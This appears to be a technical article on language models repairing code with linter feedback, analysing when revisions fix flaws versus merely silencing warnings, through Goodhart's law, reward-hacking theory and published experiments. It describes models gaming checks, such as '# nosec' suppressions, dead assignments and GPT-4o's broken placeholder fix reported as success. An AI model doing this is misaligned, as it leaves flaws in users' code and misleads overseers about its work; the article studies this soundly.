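# Repairing AI-written code with a linter in the loop: when the feedback removes the flaw and when it removes only the warning

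## What a linter sees and how a repair loop uses it

A linter, or static analyzer, is a program that examines source code without running it and reports the places that match its rules. A rule describes a pattern that often accompanies a flaw, such as a database query built by joining strings, or an error that a program catches and then ignores. Each reported match is an alert. Programmers have long run linters in their editors and before merging a change. Now that large language models write much code, the alerts often go to a model instead of a person. The model writes a program, the linter checks it, and the model revises it until the linter reports no alerts or the budget runs out. This process is called a repair loop, and the linter that guides the revisions is called the guiding checker.

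A linter is useful in a repair loop because it takes little compute to run and every alert comes with a line number and a reason, which a model can act on immediately. But an alert can also disappear for reasons other than the flaw being repaired.

### From text to tree, and from source to sink

A linter first parses a program's text into a syntax tree, in which each node stands for one construct of the language, such as a function, an assignment, a call or an error handler. Bandit, a free security linter for Python, builds such a tree for every file and runs small plugins on its nodes, according to its maintainers at PyCQA. The plugin for ignored errors appears to run only on "ExceptHandler" nodes, based on its source code at OpenStack, the project where Bandit began.

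Semgrep's rules use syntax similar to the code they match, and each rule maps to a class in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, according to Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. Pylint checks for more than security problems. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) count 127 checks for likely errors, 155 for warnings and 55 for conventions, such as the spelling of variable names.

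CodeQL is a heavier tool. According to its documentation, its database holds the code's syntax tree, a control flow graph (the order in which statements can run), and a data flow graph (where values travel). A path query on that database returns pairs of sources and sinks where information can flow from the source to the sink. For example, the source might be a field in a web form and the sink the call that runs a database query.

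Bandit and CodeQL check for SQL injection differently. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and an injection happens when an attacker's input becomes part of the query itself. Bandit's *B608* rule looks for strings that resemble SQL and are built by string operations. It reports them with low confidence, or with medium confidence if the string goes into a standard call that executes queries. The rule does not check where the inserted text came from, but CodeQL's rule does. In *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a complaint on CodeQL's issue tracker, a user had code that Bandit flagged and CodeQL did not. The reply pointed out that the code only created and returned a string, so the analysis had no dangerous call to connect it to.

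Which tool was right depends on the rest of the program. If an attacker's text later reaches the database through that string, CodeQL missed a flaw. If the program fills the string only from its own constants, Bandit raised a false alarm, which is an alert on code without the target flaw (the defect the rule exists to catch). Bandit has raised false alarms on its own code. In a change attached to the issue *# nosec with bandit ID doesn't work properly sometimes*, Eric Brown dealt with an alert about an unsafe XML parser in code that only generated XML.

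Flaws that a linter misses are just as easy to construct. CodeQL's page *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* gives an example in which a programmer uses the safe mechanism for passing a value to a query but puts quotation marks around the placeholder. The database library adds its own quotation marks, which leaves the query open to injection. The line contains no string operation, so it doesn't match the pattern B608 describes.

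### The loop

Stripped of detail, a repair loop fits in a few lines:

```
program = model(task)
repeat at most N times:
    alerts = linter(program)
    if there are no alerts: stop
    candidate = model(task, program, alerts)
    if candidate scores at least as well as program:
        program = candidate
```

Blyth and colleagues use Bandit and Pylint as the linter and GPT-4o as the model. They insert the description of each alert into the code just above the lines it concerns, put start and end tags around those lines, and ask the model to return the whole program with the marked issues fixed. The model may edit any part of the program. They try giving it one, two, three, five or all alerts per round, with more serious ones more likely to come first, and stop after ten rounds.

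The line that decides whether to keep a revision matters most. In their scheme each security alert weighs 30, 20 or 10 points according to its severity, and each Pylint alert weighs 3. A program that passes all its tests scores minus the sum of its weights; a program that fails any test scores minus infinity. So a revision that removes one security alert of medium severity and adds six complaints about style still counts as progress, by two points. And if the old and the new version both fail their tests, the version with the lower sum wins. This tie-break is no rare event, since only about 37% of the first drafts passed. For the rest, the loop could reward a cleaner report on a program that did not work before and does not work now. (As printed, the algorithm runs only while the score is above zero, which it can never be. "Below zero" is presumably what they ran.)

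Other designs leave out the comparison. *LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for Java that first gets the code to compile, then to pass the given tests, and only then runs PMD, a linter with over 400 built-in rules. As the paper describes it, the PMD stage reads the report, prompts the model to fix the violations, and repeats until none remain or it reaches the limit. The system recompiles after every change, which catches code that no longer compiles but not code that compiles and does the wrong thing.

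Some loops do not show the model the linter's report. Lunghi and colleagues describe one method, PromSec, in which Bandit supplies only the score and the signal to stop, while a separate network proposes how to change the code. They also describe FDSP, in which the model reads Bandit's report, drafts several candidate fixes and refines the code with each until Bandit reports nothing. When Lunghi and colleagues rebuilt FDSP for their own experiments, they had to discard candidates that did not parse, because an analyzer reports nothing on such code and it would pass as clean. Pylint is safer here because it reports a syntax error as an alert.

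### One error handler, four revisions

A small example shows what can become of an alert. A shop imports a list of orders into its database, and one faulty order must not hold up the others:

```python
for order in orders:
    try:
        database.insert(order)
    except Exception:
        pass
```

In Python, `except Exception` catches nearly every kind of error, and `pass` means "do nothing". If the database rejects an order, the order is lost and nobody finds out, which is the target flaw. Bandit's rule B110 flags the handler, and each of the following revisions removes the alert.

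| The handler after revision | A rejected order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `except Exception:` followed by `logging.exception("order not saved")` | leaves an entry in the log; the import goes on | solved |
| `except Exception:` followed by `failed = True`, which nothing ever reads | is lost without a trace | silenced |
| `except Exception:` followed by `raise` | stops the import; later orders never arrive | broken |
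| `except Exception:  # nosec` followed by `pass` | is lost without a trace | silenced, by suppression |

A revision solves the problem if it removes both the alert and the flaw and the program works. It silences the alert if the alert is gone and the program works, but the flaw remains. It breaks the program if the program no longer does its task. A suppression is a comment or setting that stops the linter from reporting violations of a rule in a given place, such as Bandit's `# nosec` comment.

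The documentation supports these verdicts. OpenStack's *B110* page explains that a burst of errors can be a sign of an attack, so a program should at least log them. Astral's *try-except-pass (S110)*, which covers the same rule in the linter Ruff, recommends the logging line as the replacement. Bandit's developers clearly knew how narrow the pattern was. In their test file for the rule, a handler whose whole body is the useless assignment `a = 2` has the comment "good", and a handler with `pass` and then `a = 2` has the comment "silly, but ok".

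In a loop like this one, `continue` does exactly what `pass` does, so swapping them leaves the flaw in place, but a related rule, OpenStack's *B112*, flags `continue`. B110 doesn't check handlers for specific error types unless someone turns that option on. If the model narrows the handler to `except ConnectionError: pass`, the B110 alert therefore goes away by default, but every order that hits a dropped connection is still lost.

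Adding Pylint as a second linter is of limited help because its *broad-exception-caught / W0718* check flags any plain `except Exception`, whether the handler is good or bad. Pylint's example of problematic code is a handler that assigns a value, much like the silenced revision above, but the logging handler catches the same broad class of errors and draws the same alert. Following Pylint's advice can also trigger a new alert. For a handler that names no error type, *bare-except / W0702* suggests `except Exception`, which W0718 flags.

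Each of these outcomes depends on what the program is meant to do as well as on its code. `raise` would be the right repair in a program that should halt at the first bad record. It is wrong here because the shop doesn't want that, and no linter has access to what the shop wants.

Suppressing a warning can also be proper. OpenDev's *Enable try_except_pass Bandit test* changes code that creates user roles. Before creating a role, the program looks it up to make sure it does not exist yet. The lookup normally returns a "not found" error, which the program should ignore. The alert was therefore a false alarm, and the programmer added `# nosec` with seven lines explaining why. The suppression left a record of that judgment for the next reader, which a meaningless assignment would not have done.

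The terms solved, silenced and broken come from Lunghi and colleagues, who also use two other labels in their experiments. "Already broken" covers programs that did not work before the linter was used. "Did nothing" covers cases in which the rule still matches or the original code was already secure. The researchers judge security and function for each program as a whole, so a case counts as silenced if the model repairs the flagged flaw but an unrelated weakness remains elsewhere. Their figures for silenced alerts are therefore upper bounds, and their figures for solved alerts are lower bounds.

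### A placeholder where a table name belongs

Broken revisions can look perfectly respectable. Blyth and colleagues illustrate their prompt with a function that counts the rows in a database table. (The task line above the code asks for something else, a function that posts data to a web address; this looks like a slip.) The original inserts the name of the table into the query:

```python
query = f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}"
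cursor.execute(query)
```

Bandit flags the inserted name as a possible injection, with reason, since whoever controls `table_name` can write part of the query. GPT-4o's revision replaces the name with a placeholder and hands the name over separately:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

This is the standard remedy for SQL injection, and GPT-4o labelled it as such in a comment. It would be correct for a customer's name or an order number, but it cannot work for a table name. A program that uses the database engine SQLite first prepares a statement, then binds values to its placeholders, then runs it. According to SQLite's introduction to its programming interface, a placeholder can replace a string, a number or another literal value, but placeholders "may not be used for column or table names". A contributor to the SQLite forum thread *SELECT using variables*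 explains that SQLite has to know all the names to plan the query, and that it makes the plan before any values arrive.

In the Bandit issue *not distinguishing sql statement with mixed stringbased query construction and sanitised parameterised*, pindge describes the same problem with a deletion query that inserted a table name as text. When the developer replaced the name with a placeholder, SQLite raised an `OperationalError` for a syntax error near the placeholder. It is easy to miss that placeholders cannot stand for table or column names. In the Python forum thread *Unexpected behavior in sqlite3 module with query parameterization*, a user who had just learned of this restriction found it counterintuitive, because an inserted column name is as open to injection as an inserted value.

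So the revised function fails on every table. GPT-4o's version keeps a handler that catches and prints every SQLite error, so the function doesn't crash. It returns `None`, Python's "no value", whether the table is empty or has a million rows.

Blyth and colleagues write that in this example "two errors were successfully resolved". Of the three alerts in the prompt, the one for the missing module description remained, so the two must be the badly named variable and the SQL injection. Both alerts did disappear, but the program was not successfully repaired, because the injection is gone only as a result of the query never running.

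Whether their loop would have kept the revision depends on the tests. By their weights, the original's three alerts add up to 26 points, and the one that remains in the revision is worth 3. If the original passed its tests and the tests call the function on a real table, the revision's score drops to minus infinity and the loop rejects it. If the original failed its tests for some other reason, the tie-break applies and the loop keeps the broken query because it has the lower alert score. A single run against a small database would have exposed the fault. Such a run is an independent test if the loop did not use its result, and without an independent test, a reader of the final report cannot tell this revision from a real repair.

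The natural repair does not clear the alert. A careful programmer would check `table_name` against a list of permitted tables and then insert it into the query as before. This removes the injection, but the program still assembles an SQL string, so B608 still matches. If the tables are few and known in advance, the programmer can write a complete query for each and have the function select one, which removes both the injection and the alert. The function in the example accepts any database, so the remaining option is to suppress the alert and give a reason. A model instructed to bring the alerts to zero has an incentive to use the placeholder instead.

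### Two senses of teaching

People often say that a linter "teaches" a model to write better code, which can mean either training the model or giving it feedback in a prompt. A repair loop does the second. The linter's alerts influence the next revision, and perhaps later ones in the same session, for as long as they remain in the model's context, the text it works from. They don't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to any prompt, so in a fresh session the model is as likely as before to write the same swallowed error. The loop needs no access to the model's internals, so anyone can run it on a model that a company rents out over the internet.

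Training on the linter's verdict does change the model's weights. A developer has the model write many programs, runs the linter on each, and adjusts the weights so that programs with clean reports become more likely. The new weights affect every program the model writes afterward, even when the prompt contains no alerts.

In a repair loop, the false repair of the row-counting function breaks only that function, and the next person to run it may well notice. If a training run scores the same revision as a success, the model becomes slightly more likely to put placeholders where table names belong, in programs that no linter will check.

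## Theory: how a fixed rule and the flaw it stands for come apart

A linter rule is useful because code that contains the pattern it flags often contains the flaw too. That correlation comes from code whose writers were not trying to avoid the pattern. In a repair loop, the model edits the program until the pattern is gone, so the correlation may not hold for the edited code.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

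In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives both versions and explains that optimizing a proxy (a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one wants) usually improves the true goal at first. Then the correlation between the two breaks down, and further optimization makes the true goal worse. In a repair loop, the proxy is the number of alerts, and the goal is a working program without the flaws.

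*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together. The mildest is regressional. Suppose a model drafts ten versions of a program and the loop keeps the one with the fewest alerts. Each version's alert count is its number of flaws plus an error, which false alarms raise and missed flaws lower. The chosen version probably has fewer flaws than the average one, so this method is still better than choosing at random. But the chosen version probably also has more flaws that the linter missed, so it is worse than its count suggests. This happens with any inexact measure.

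In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the code into a region where the old relationship between alerts and flaws no longer holds. Bandit's rule B110 covers handlers that contain only `pass`, presumably because people usually swallow errors that way. A handler that sets a variable nobody reads is probably rare in human code, so the rule misses little by ignoring it, until a model has to reach zero alerts and starts writing such handlers. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, meaning that the rule is a simplification that was good enough for the code people had looked at. They separate it from a change in regime, where the relationship itself changes beyond some point. For example, fewer alerts may mean fewer flaws down to one alert, but the programs with none include empty files and files that the linter cannot parse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional and extremal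 Goodhart to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the change is so sudden.

Causal Goodhart can occur in ordinary code, when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which teaches them nothing. Similarly, a `# nosec` comment on a real flaw removes the linter's warning but not the flaw. Naming alerts are a subtler case. Programmers in a hurry may both choose bad variable names and make more mistakes, so a file with many naming alerts is a good place to look for bugs, but renaming the variables clears the alerts without fixing the bugs.

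In the adversarial variant, a second party has different aims. Bandit is free, so someone trying to get a back door into a project that accepts any contribution with a clean report can run it privately and revise the code until it passes. The second party doesn't have to be hostile, though. In the (possibly apocryphal) story behind the term "cobra effect", the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Similarly, a model rewarded in training for each alert it removed could get more reward by filling its first drafts with code that silently ignores errors and then repairing it. Rewarding a low final count instead would remove that particular incentive.

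El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how common very large discrepancies are. For a linter, this gap plausibly has a long tail. Most of its errors do little harm, but one missed injection flaw can expose an entire database, and the alert count is the same in both cases.

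### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimizing a proxy could make things worse at all. They work in the setting of reinforcement learning, where an agent moves through a set of states by choosing actions and collects rewards. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, and J is the total reward that a policy earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, A and B, that they rank in opposite orders:

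```
J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B)   and   J_true(A) > J_true(B)
```

If no such pair exists, raising the proxy cannot lower the true reward, so the proxy is unhackable. A tie does not count as a reversal.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. As a rule of thumb, a proxy can safely omit things if together they matter less than any single thing it includes. Few sets of linter rules would pass that test. For Bandit's to pass, all the flaws it has no rule for would together have to matter less than one swallowed error.

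The main theorem applies when the set of available policies contains an open set, which means roughly that one can shift some policy's probabilities a little in any direction. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Limiting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or to policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't help, because both sets still contain an open set.

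Suppose a model can respond to an alert in three ways. The proxy reward is 1 if the alert is cleared, and the true reward is 1 if the flaw is repaired.

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| always repair the flaw | 1 | 1 |
| always silence the alert | 1 | 0 |
| always leave the code alone | 0 | 0 |
| repair half, leave half alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| repair 30%, silence 70% | 1 | 0.3 |

No two of the three pure policies form a reversed pair. Repairing and silencing tie on the proxy, while silencing and leaving alone tie on the true reward. A reversal appears once the model can mix its responses. The last policy in the table beats the one above it on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward. The proof generalizes this example. A policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. When two such functions rank policies differently, changing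 these frequencies in some direction raises one function and lowers the other. An open set of policies always contains two that differ in that direction, and they form a reversed pair.

The example also assumes that a silenced flaw is no worse than a flagged one. This assumption favors silencing, because a warning can still draw a reviewer's attention to the flaw. If silencing is worse than leaving the code alone, there is a reversal even among the pure policies.

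The theorem has less bearing on repair loops than it might seem to. Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. A repair loop searches through programs rather than policies, and there are only finitely many programs up to any given length. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove a more hopeful result, that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. They don't show that anyone can find this proxy, or that a linter comes close to it.

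For linters, a single reversed pair is enough to settle the question anyway. GPT-4o's rewrite of the row-counting function cleared two alerts, one of them for a possible injection, but the function can no longer count rows. For a user whose table names all come from trusted code, the program got worse even though its proxy score improved. Tests can block such reversals only when they detect them. Training on a linter's verdict comes closer to the theorem's setting, because a small change to the weights slightly shifts the probability of every kind of revision.

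Skalse and colleagues also caution that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", because a search may never come across the reversed pairs. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition. It starts from a base policy under which proxy and true reward are correlated, and counts optimization as reward hacking only if the true reward falls below the base policy's. If the base is a model's first drafts, a loop that repairs six flaws and only silences the warnings for four others would not count as reward hacking, though four of its ten cleared alerts would be misleading. Neither definition requires the model's weights to change, and Pan, He and colleagues observed reward hacking in a loop that ran on prompts alone (*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, 2024).

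### A loop that comes with a guarantee

Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a specification, use a loop that looks almost the same and comes with a proof. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Solar-Lezama and four colleagues. The name, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), dates from 2008. A synthesizer proposes a program, and a checker searches for a counterexample, an input on which the program violates the specification. If the checker finds one, the synthesizer adds it to a list and proposes a program that works for every input on the list. The loop ends when the checker finds no more counterexamples.

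A University of Washington course page gives a small example, a function that should return 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. The template allows 243 candidate programs. The synthesizer first tries a program that always returns 0, and the checker finds the counterexample 5. The next candidate returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, and the checker finds the counterexample −3. The third candidate is correct. Two counterexamples were enough because each ruled out every program that fails on that input, including the one being checked.

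The guarantee holds only if the checker is sound. *Sciduction* (2012) calls a verifier sound if it outputs "yes" only when the program satisfies the specification. When a loop around such a verifier stops, the result is correct for all inputs, however the synthesizer produced it. But the loop may never stop. Solar-Lezama gives the example of finding a constant c such that x never equals y + c. No constant works for all x and y, but some constant works for any finite list of pairs, so the synthesizer can always propose another candidate and the checker can always refute it. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) guarantees termination only when the number of candidate programs is finite. The worst outcome with a sound verifier is therefore that the loop produces nothing, whereas a loop around a linter can stop early and return a bad program with no warnings.

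Part of the difference comes from the feedback. A counterexample is an input on which the program does the wrong thing, so a cosmetic edit can't remove it. If the checker for the order import could supply a rejected order and detect that the program kept no record of it, replacing `pass` with a useless assignment would not fix the failure. An alert depends on how the code is written, so rewording the code can be enough to remove it.

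A clean linter report is also weaker evidence of correctness than a pass from a sound verifier. Jha and Seshia distinguish two queries a synthesizer can make about a candidate program. A correctness query always returns a counterexample if the program is wrong, so getting none proves the program correct. A counterexample query returns one only if the checker finds it, so an empty result proves nothing. A clean linter report resembles that empty result. Linter feedback is even less reliable, because an alert may be a false alarm, whereas any counterexample the query returns is genuine.

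The remaining premise is a complete specification, which for a repair loop means one that no unacceptable program can satisfy. (Jha and Seshia use the term more narrowly, for a specification that allows exactly one behavior.) Solar-Lezama shows how hard this is even for sorting a list. If the specification only requires the output to be in order, a program may turn [3, 2, 4, 2, 1] into [5, 5, 5, 5, 5]. Requiring every output number to occur in the input still allows [3, 3, 3, 3, 3]. Adding that every input number must occur in the output still allows [1, 2, 3, 4, 4]. The specification is complete only when it also requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input. A sound verifier would have approved each of these wrong outputs under the specification that allowed it.

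A linter's rules describe code to avoid and don't try to specify the task, so an empty program satisfies all of them. They can also contradict the task. Lunghi and colleagues include a benchmark of web applications that must accept connections on all network addresses so that the tests can reach them, but a Semgrep rule flags that setting. A model that follows the alert typically makes the application unreachable.

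Some researchers use the loop without its premises. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) replace the formal verifier with static analysis plus a check that certain security-critical pieces of code are still in place. They describe this as trading "formal completeness for practical applicability". Their system accepts a revision only if it adds no vulnerabilities, as counted by the static analyzer. This guarantees that the number of alerts never rises, but the guarantee extends to actual vulnerabilities only as far as the analyzer detects them.

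Static analysis can still be sound. Solar-Lezama describes analyses that track the range of values each variable can take. Such an analysis can prove, without running the program, that one number always stays above another, but it also rejects some correct programs because it cannot prove them correct. This is acceptable in a synthesizer, which can search for a program that is easy to prove correct. A repair loop built around such an analysis would have the same guarantee, but only for the property the analysis proves.

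### What determinism buys

One advantage of linters over human reviewers and language models used as judges is that the same version with the same settings always gives the same verdict on the same program. A model cannot get a clean report by resubmitting the program or arguing against a rule. If an alert disappears between two rounds, the code or the settings changed, and a developer can compare the two rounds to see how. Researchers can also repeat the check later and get the same numbers.

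A fixed rule also repeats its errors on every run. If a checker instead missed a flaw 30% of the time, independently on each run, a majority vote over three runs would miss it only about 22% of the time, and more runs would reduce the figure further. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that this gain vanishes when the verdict on each candidate is fixed, because the majority of any number of calls then accepts exactly the same right and wrong answers as a single call. For example, Bandit gives the handler with the useless assignment a clean report every time it runs.

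Language models used as judges lie in between. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark were marked correct by at least six out of eight such judges, so asking again often repeats the mistake. A linter is the extreme case, since an edit that silences a rule in one program will usually silence it in the next. But a developer who finds such a blind spot can write a new rule, which will work just as reliably.

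### A round-by-round model

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) is a useful starting point for asking how many of the alerts that a loop clears are real repairs. It describes a language model working with a formal verifier as an absorbing Markov chain, a process that moves between states at random until it enters one that it cannot leave. The program has to pass four stages, each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the only end state is "Verified". As long as δ is above zero, the process is certain to reach that state, and it takes 4/δ attempts on average, or eight if δ is one half. Dantas and colleagues ran over 90,000 trials that agree with the formula, but these were simulations that drew from the distribution assumed in the proof, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show how any real model behaves.

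A loop around a linter can end with the flaw repaired or with only the alert silenced, because it stops in either case. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this. Every program starts with one real flaw and one alert. In each round, the model repairs the flaw with probability p, silences the alert with probability q, and otherwise leaves the program flagged. If a revision breaks the program, tests catch it and the loop discards it, so the program also stays flagged.

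Let r = 1 − p − q be the chance that a program is still flagged after a round. At the start of round j, a share r^(j−1) of the programs is left, and the model repairs a fraction p of them. Adding up the rounds from 1 to k gives the totals:

```
repaired after k rounds = p × (1 − r^k) / (p + q)
silenced after k rounds = q × (1 − r^k) / (p + q)
```

The ratio of programs repaired to programs where only the warning is removed is p to q after any number of rounds. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.1, the first round repairs 30 of 100 programs and removes only the warning in 10. As the rounds continue, these totals approach 75 and 25. More rounds therefore produce more clean reports, but the share that reflect a real repair stays the same. Iyengar derives a formula of the same form for a system that samples many answers and submits one that an imperfect checker accepted. As the system draws more samples,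 its success rate levels off at the share of accepted answers that are correct.

The share of alerts that a loop has cleared after k rounds is 1 − r^k, which depends only on the sum of p and q. A model that repairs 60% per round and silences 5% therefore produces the same curve as one that repairs 5% and silences 60%, and telling them apart requires an independent test, not just clean reports.

Real alerts vary in difficulty, and this changes the result. An easy case might need one line replaced, while a hard one might need half the program redesigned. Suppose there are 50 easy cases, with p at 0.6 and q at 0.05, and 50 hard ones, with p at 0.05 and q at 0.2.

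| Round | Flagged at the start (easy, hard) | Repaired | Silenced | Genuine share of newly cleared alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 50 | 32.5 | 12.5 | 72% |
| 2 | 17.5, 37.5 | 12.4 | 8.4 | 60% |
| 3 | 6.1, 28.1 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 46% |

The genuine share falls, although neither the model nor the linter has changed, because the easy cases leave the loop early and the hard ones, where silencing is four times as likely as repair, make up more of what remains. If the loop went on, the share among newly cleared alerts would approach 20%, the figure for hard cases alone. The share over all three rounds is still 65%, so the total does not show how low the share is among the most recently cleared alerts. A falling share also does not prove that the model has learned to game the linter during the session. That would require evidence that q rises for the same kind of case.

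*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes the same mechanism for programs that a model samples repeatedly until one passes a set of unit tests. They call the effect surprising at first, since each sample is independent of the last, and explain it by the mix of easy and hard tasks. Their theoretical model also has two groups of tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B on a standard programming benchmark, they put 58% of tasks in the easy group. They estimate the chance of a correct program at 87% on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, with a checker that accepts a quarter of the wrong programs. With those values, the correct share of newly accepted programs falls from 84% in the first round to 58% in the second and 42% in the third, a steeper drop than with the invented numbers.

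Stroebl and colleagues add a penalty for wrong programs that pass, which gives a reason to stop. In the invented cases, suppose a repair scores 1, a flaw that is still flagged scores 0, and a silenced flaw scores minus the penalty. With a penalty of 1, the third round does more harm than good, so the loop should stop after two. With a penalty of 2 it should stop after one round, and with a penalty of 3 it should not run at all, even if computing time is free. In their experiments, with a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared.

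The illustration leaves out many complications. A real model can use its failed attempts as input, which might raise p if they lead it to a proper repair, or raise q if they lead it to a way around the rule. Revisions can also introduce new alerts, and some alerts are false alarms.

### Flaws the checker never reports

So far every flaw has come with an alert. Many do not, and for those the loop offers no guidance at all. As Lunghi and colleagues put it, "guidance can only address the weaknesses that the analyzer reports". If d is the share of flaws that the linter reports, a loop whose cases are all alike can remove at most this share of them through its guidance, even with unlimited rounds:

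```
d × p / (p + q)
```

If a linter reports 40% of the flaws and 75% of the alerts the model clears reflect real fixes, the loop removes at most 30% of the flaws. A better model can raise the 75% to 100%, but it doesn't change d, the share of flaws the linter reports, so the loop can remove at most 40%. This limit can be low. On one benchmark, Lunghi and colleagues found that Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure.

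Pattern rules cannot detect some kinds of flaw. Lunghi and colleagues list errors in business logic, missing authorization checks and vulnerabilities that depend on what happens at run time. Suppose a shop's website lets any logged-in customer view any order by changing the order number in the URL. Each line of the program may be fine. The flaw is a missing check, and to report it a linter would need information about who is allowed to see which orders.

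The linter's blind spots limit how much its guidance can help, but they don't limit the undetected damage that a revision can do. A model that rewrites a whole function may repair an unreported flaw by chance or because it recognizes the problem from its training, but it may equally well add one. Chen and colleagues use the term "latent security degradation" for revisions that remove or weaken a protection without triggering any rule, for example by deleting a function that validates input.

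## Experiments scored by the checker that guided the repair

Most of the evidence that repair loops work comes from one design. Researchers count the linter's alerts on a model's first drafts, let the model revise the drafts using the linter's reports, and count again with the same linter. A lower count shows that the model can act on alerts. It doesn't show that the programs still work, so many of these researchers also run tests. They need independent scoring, like that used by Lunghi and colleagues, to find out whether the flaws are gone.

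### An early loop and a second opinion

*Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (Alrashedy and Aljasser, 2023) describes an early version of this experiment, using 470 programming tasks collected from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Many involve databases, operating systems or web addresses, where security mistakes are common. GPT-4 wrote a program for each task and then tried to remove security problems in several ways. The researchers checked the results with Bandit, which had guided some of the revisions, and with CodeQL, which had guided none. The table gives the share of programs that each tool flagged.

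| How GPT-4 revised its drafts | Bandit | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| no revision | 40.2% | 17.9% |
| looked for a security issue and fixed it | 25.1% | 9.6% |
| explained its own code, then fixed it | 24.8% | 8.7% |
| read Bandit's report | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| read Bandit's report and explained it | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| also drafted several possible fixes (FDSP) | 7.4% | 7.7% |

Since FDSP runs until Bandit's report is clean, its final Bandit rate is the share of programs on which it ran out of attempts. Blyth and colleagues cite this rate as 7.4% in one place and 9.4% in another. The original FDSP paper gives 7.4%, and its closest figure to 9.4% is the 9.3% for plain Bandit feedback.

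After GPT-4's repairs, Bandit flagged 9.3% of programs when GPT-4 had been given Bandit's report and about 25% when it had not. By CodeQL's count, the report made almost no difference. CodeQL flagged 9.1% of programs with the report, which is no better than the 8.7% when GPT-4 explained its own code instead. Some of the Bandit alerts that GPT-4 cleared were probably false alarms that CodeQL would not have reported. In other cases, GPT-4 may have silenced Bandit's warning and left the flaw. CodeQL also misses some flaws, so its counts can't show how often each happened. Bandit's report was more useful to the weaker models. With GPT-3.5, CodeQL flagged 6.4% of programs when the model had the report and 8.9% when it only explained its code.

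In the study, Bandit's rate fell by 30.8 percentage points and CodeQL's fell by 8.8. Blyth and colleagues confuse the two when they credit the study with a 30.8% reduction in issues that CodeQL flagged.

FDSP's lead over plain feedback seems to come mostly from extra attempts. When GPT-4 drafted one possible fix instead of several, 10.0% of programs stayed flagged, slightly more than with plain feedback. But the drafts contained useful knowledge. In a draft for the row-counting function, GPT-4 noted the restriction on placeholders that GPT-4o later overlooked. Injection flaws were the hardest to clear, and GPT-4 left 80% of the SQL injection cases unresolved.

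Alrashedy and Aljasser don't report whether the revised programs still worked. They acknowledge that a security fix can break a program and explain that tests are hard to write for code that depends on outside systems.

### Ten rounds with Bandit and Pylint

Blyth and colleagues used the same 470 tasks, added tests to the loop, and ran GPT-4o for up to ten rounds. According to their abstract, the share of insecure programs fell from over 40% to 13%, and the share with violations of naming, documentation and layout conventions fell from over 80% to 11%. The 13% and 11% are each the best result from five settings, which differ in how many alerts the model gets per round. The model got two alerts per round for the 13% and five for the 11%.

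The choice of setting probably matters little for security. The final rates range from 13.4% to 15.3%, a narrower spread than among the first drafts, which GPT-4o wrote before the settings could have any effect. The choice matters more for conventions, as one alert per round left 33% of programs with a violation.

GPT-4o was best at resolving alerts that call for a routine addition. It resolved 83% to 89% of the alerts about missing documentation, but Pylint only checks that a description exists, so a wrong description also clears the alert. GPT-4o had more trouble with Pylint's alerts for likely errors. About 21% of first drafts had at least one, and 14% to 16% of final programs still did.

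Between 36% and 38% of the first drafts passed their tests, compared with at most 48% of the final programs. This gain is weak evidence about the linters, because the tests also guided the repair. GPT-4o received the error messages from failed tests as well as the feedback from Bandit and Pylint.

The loop never replaces a passing program with a failing one, so the pass rate could not fall, and every program that failed at the end had failed in every earlier round. For more than half of the tasks, therefore, the loop chose which revisions to keep by alert score alone.

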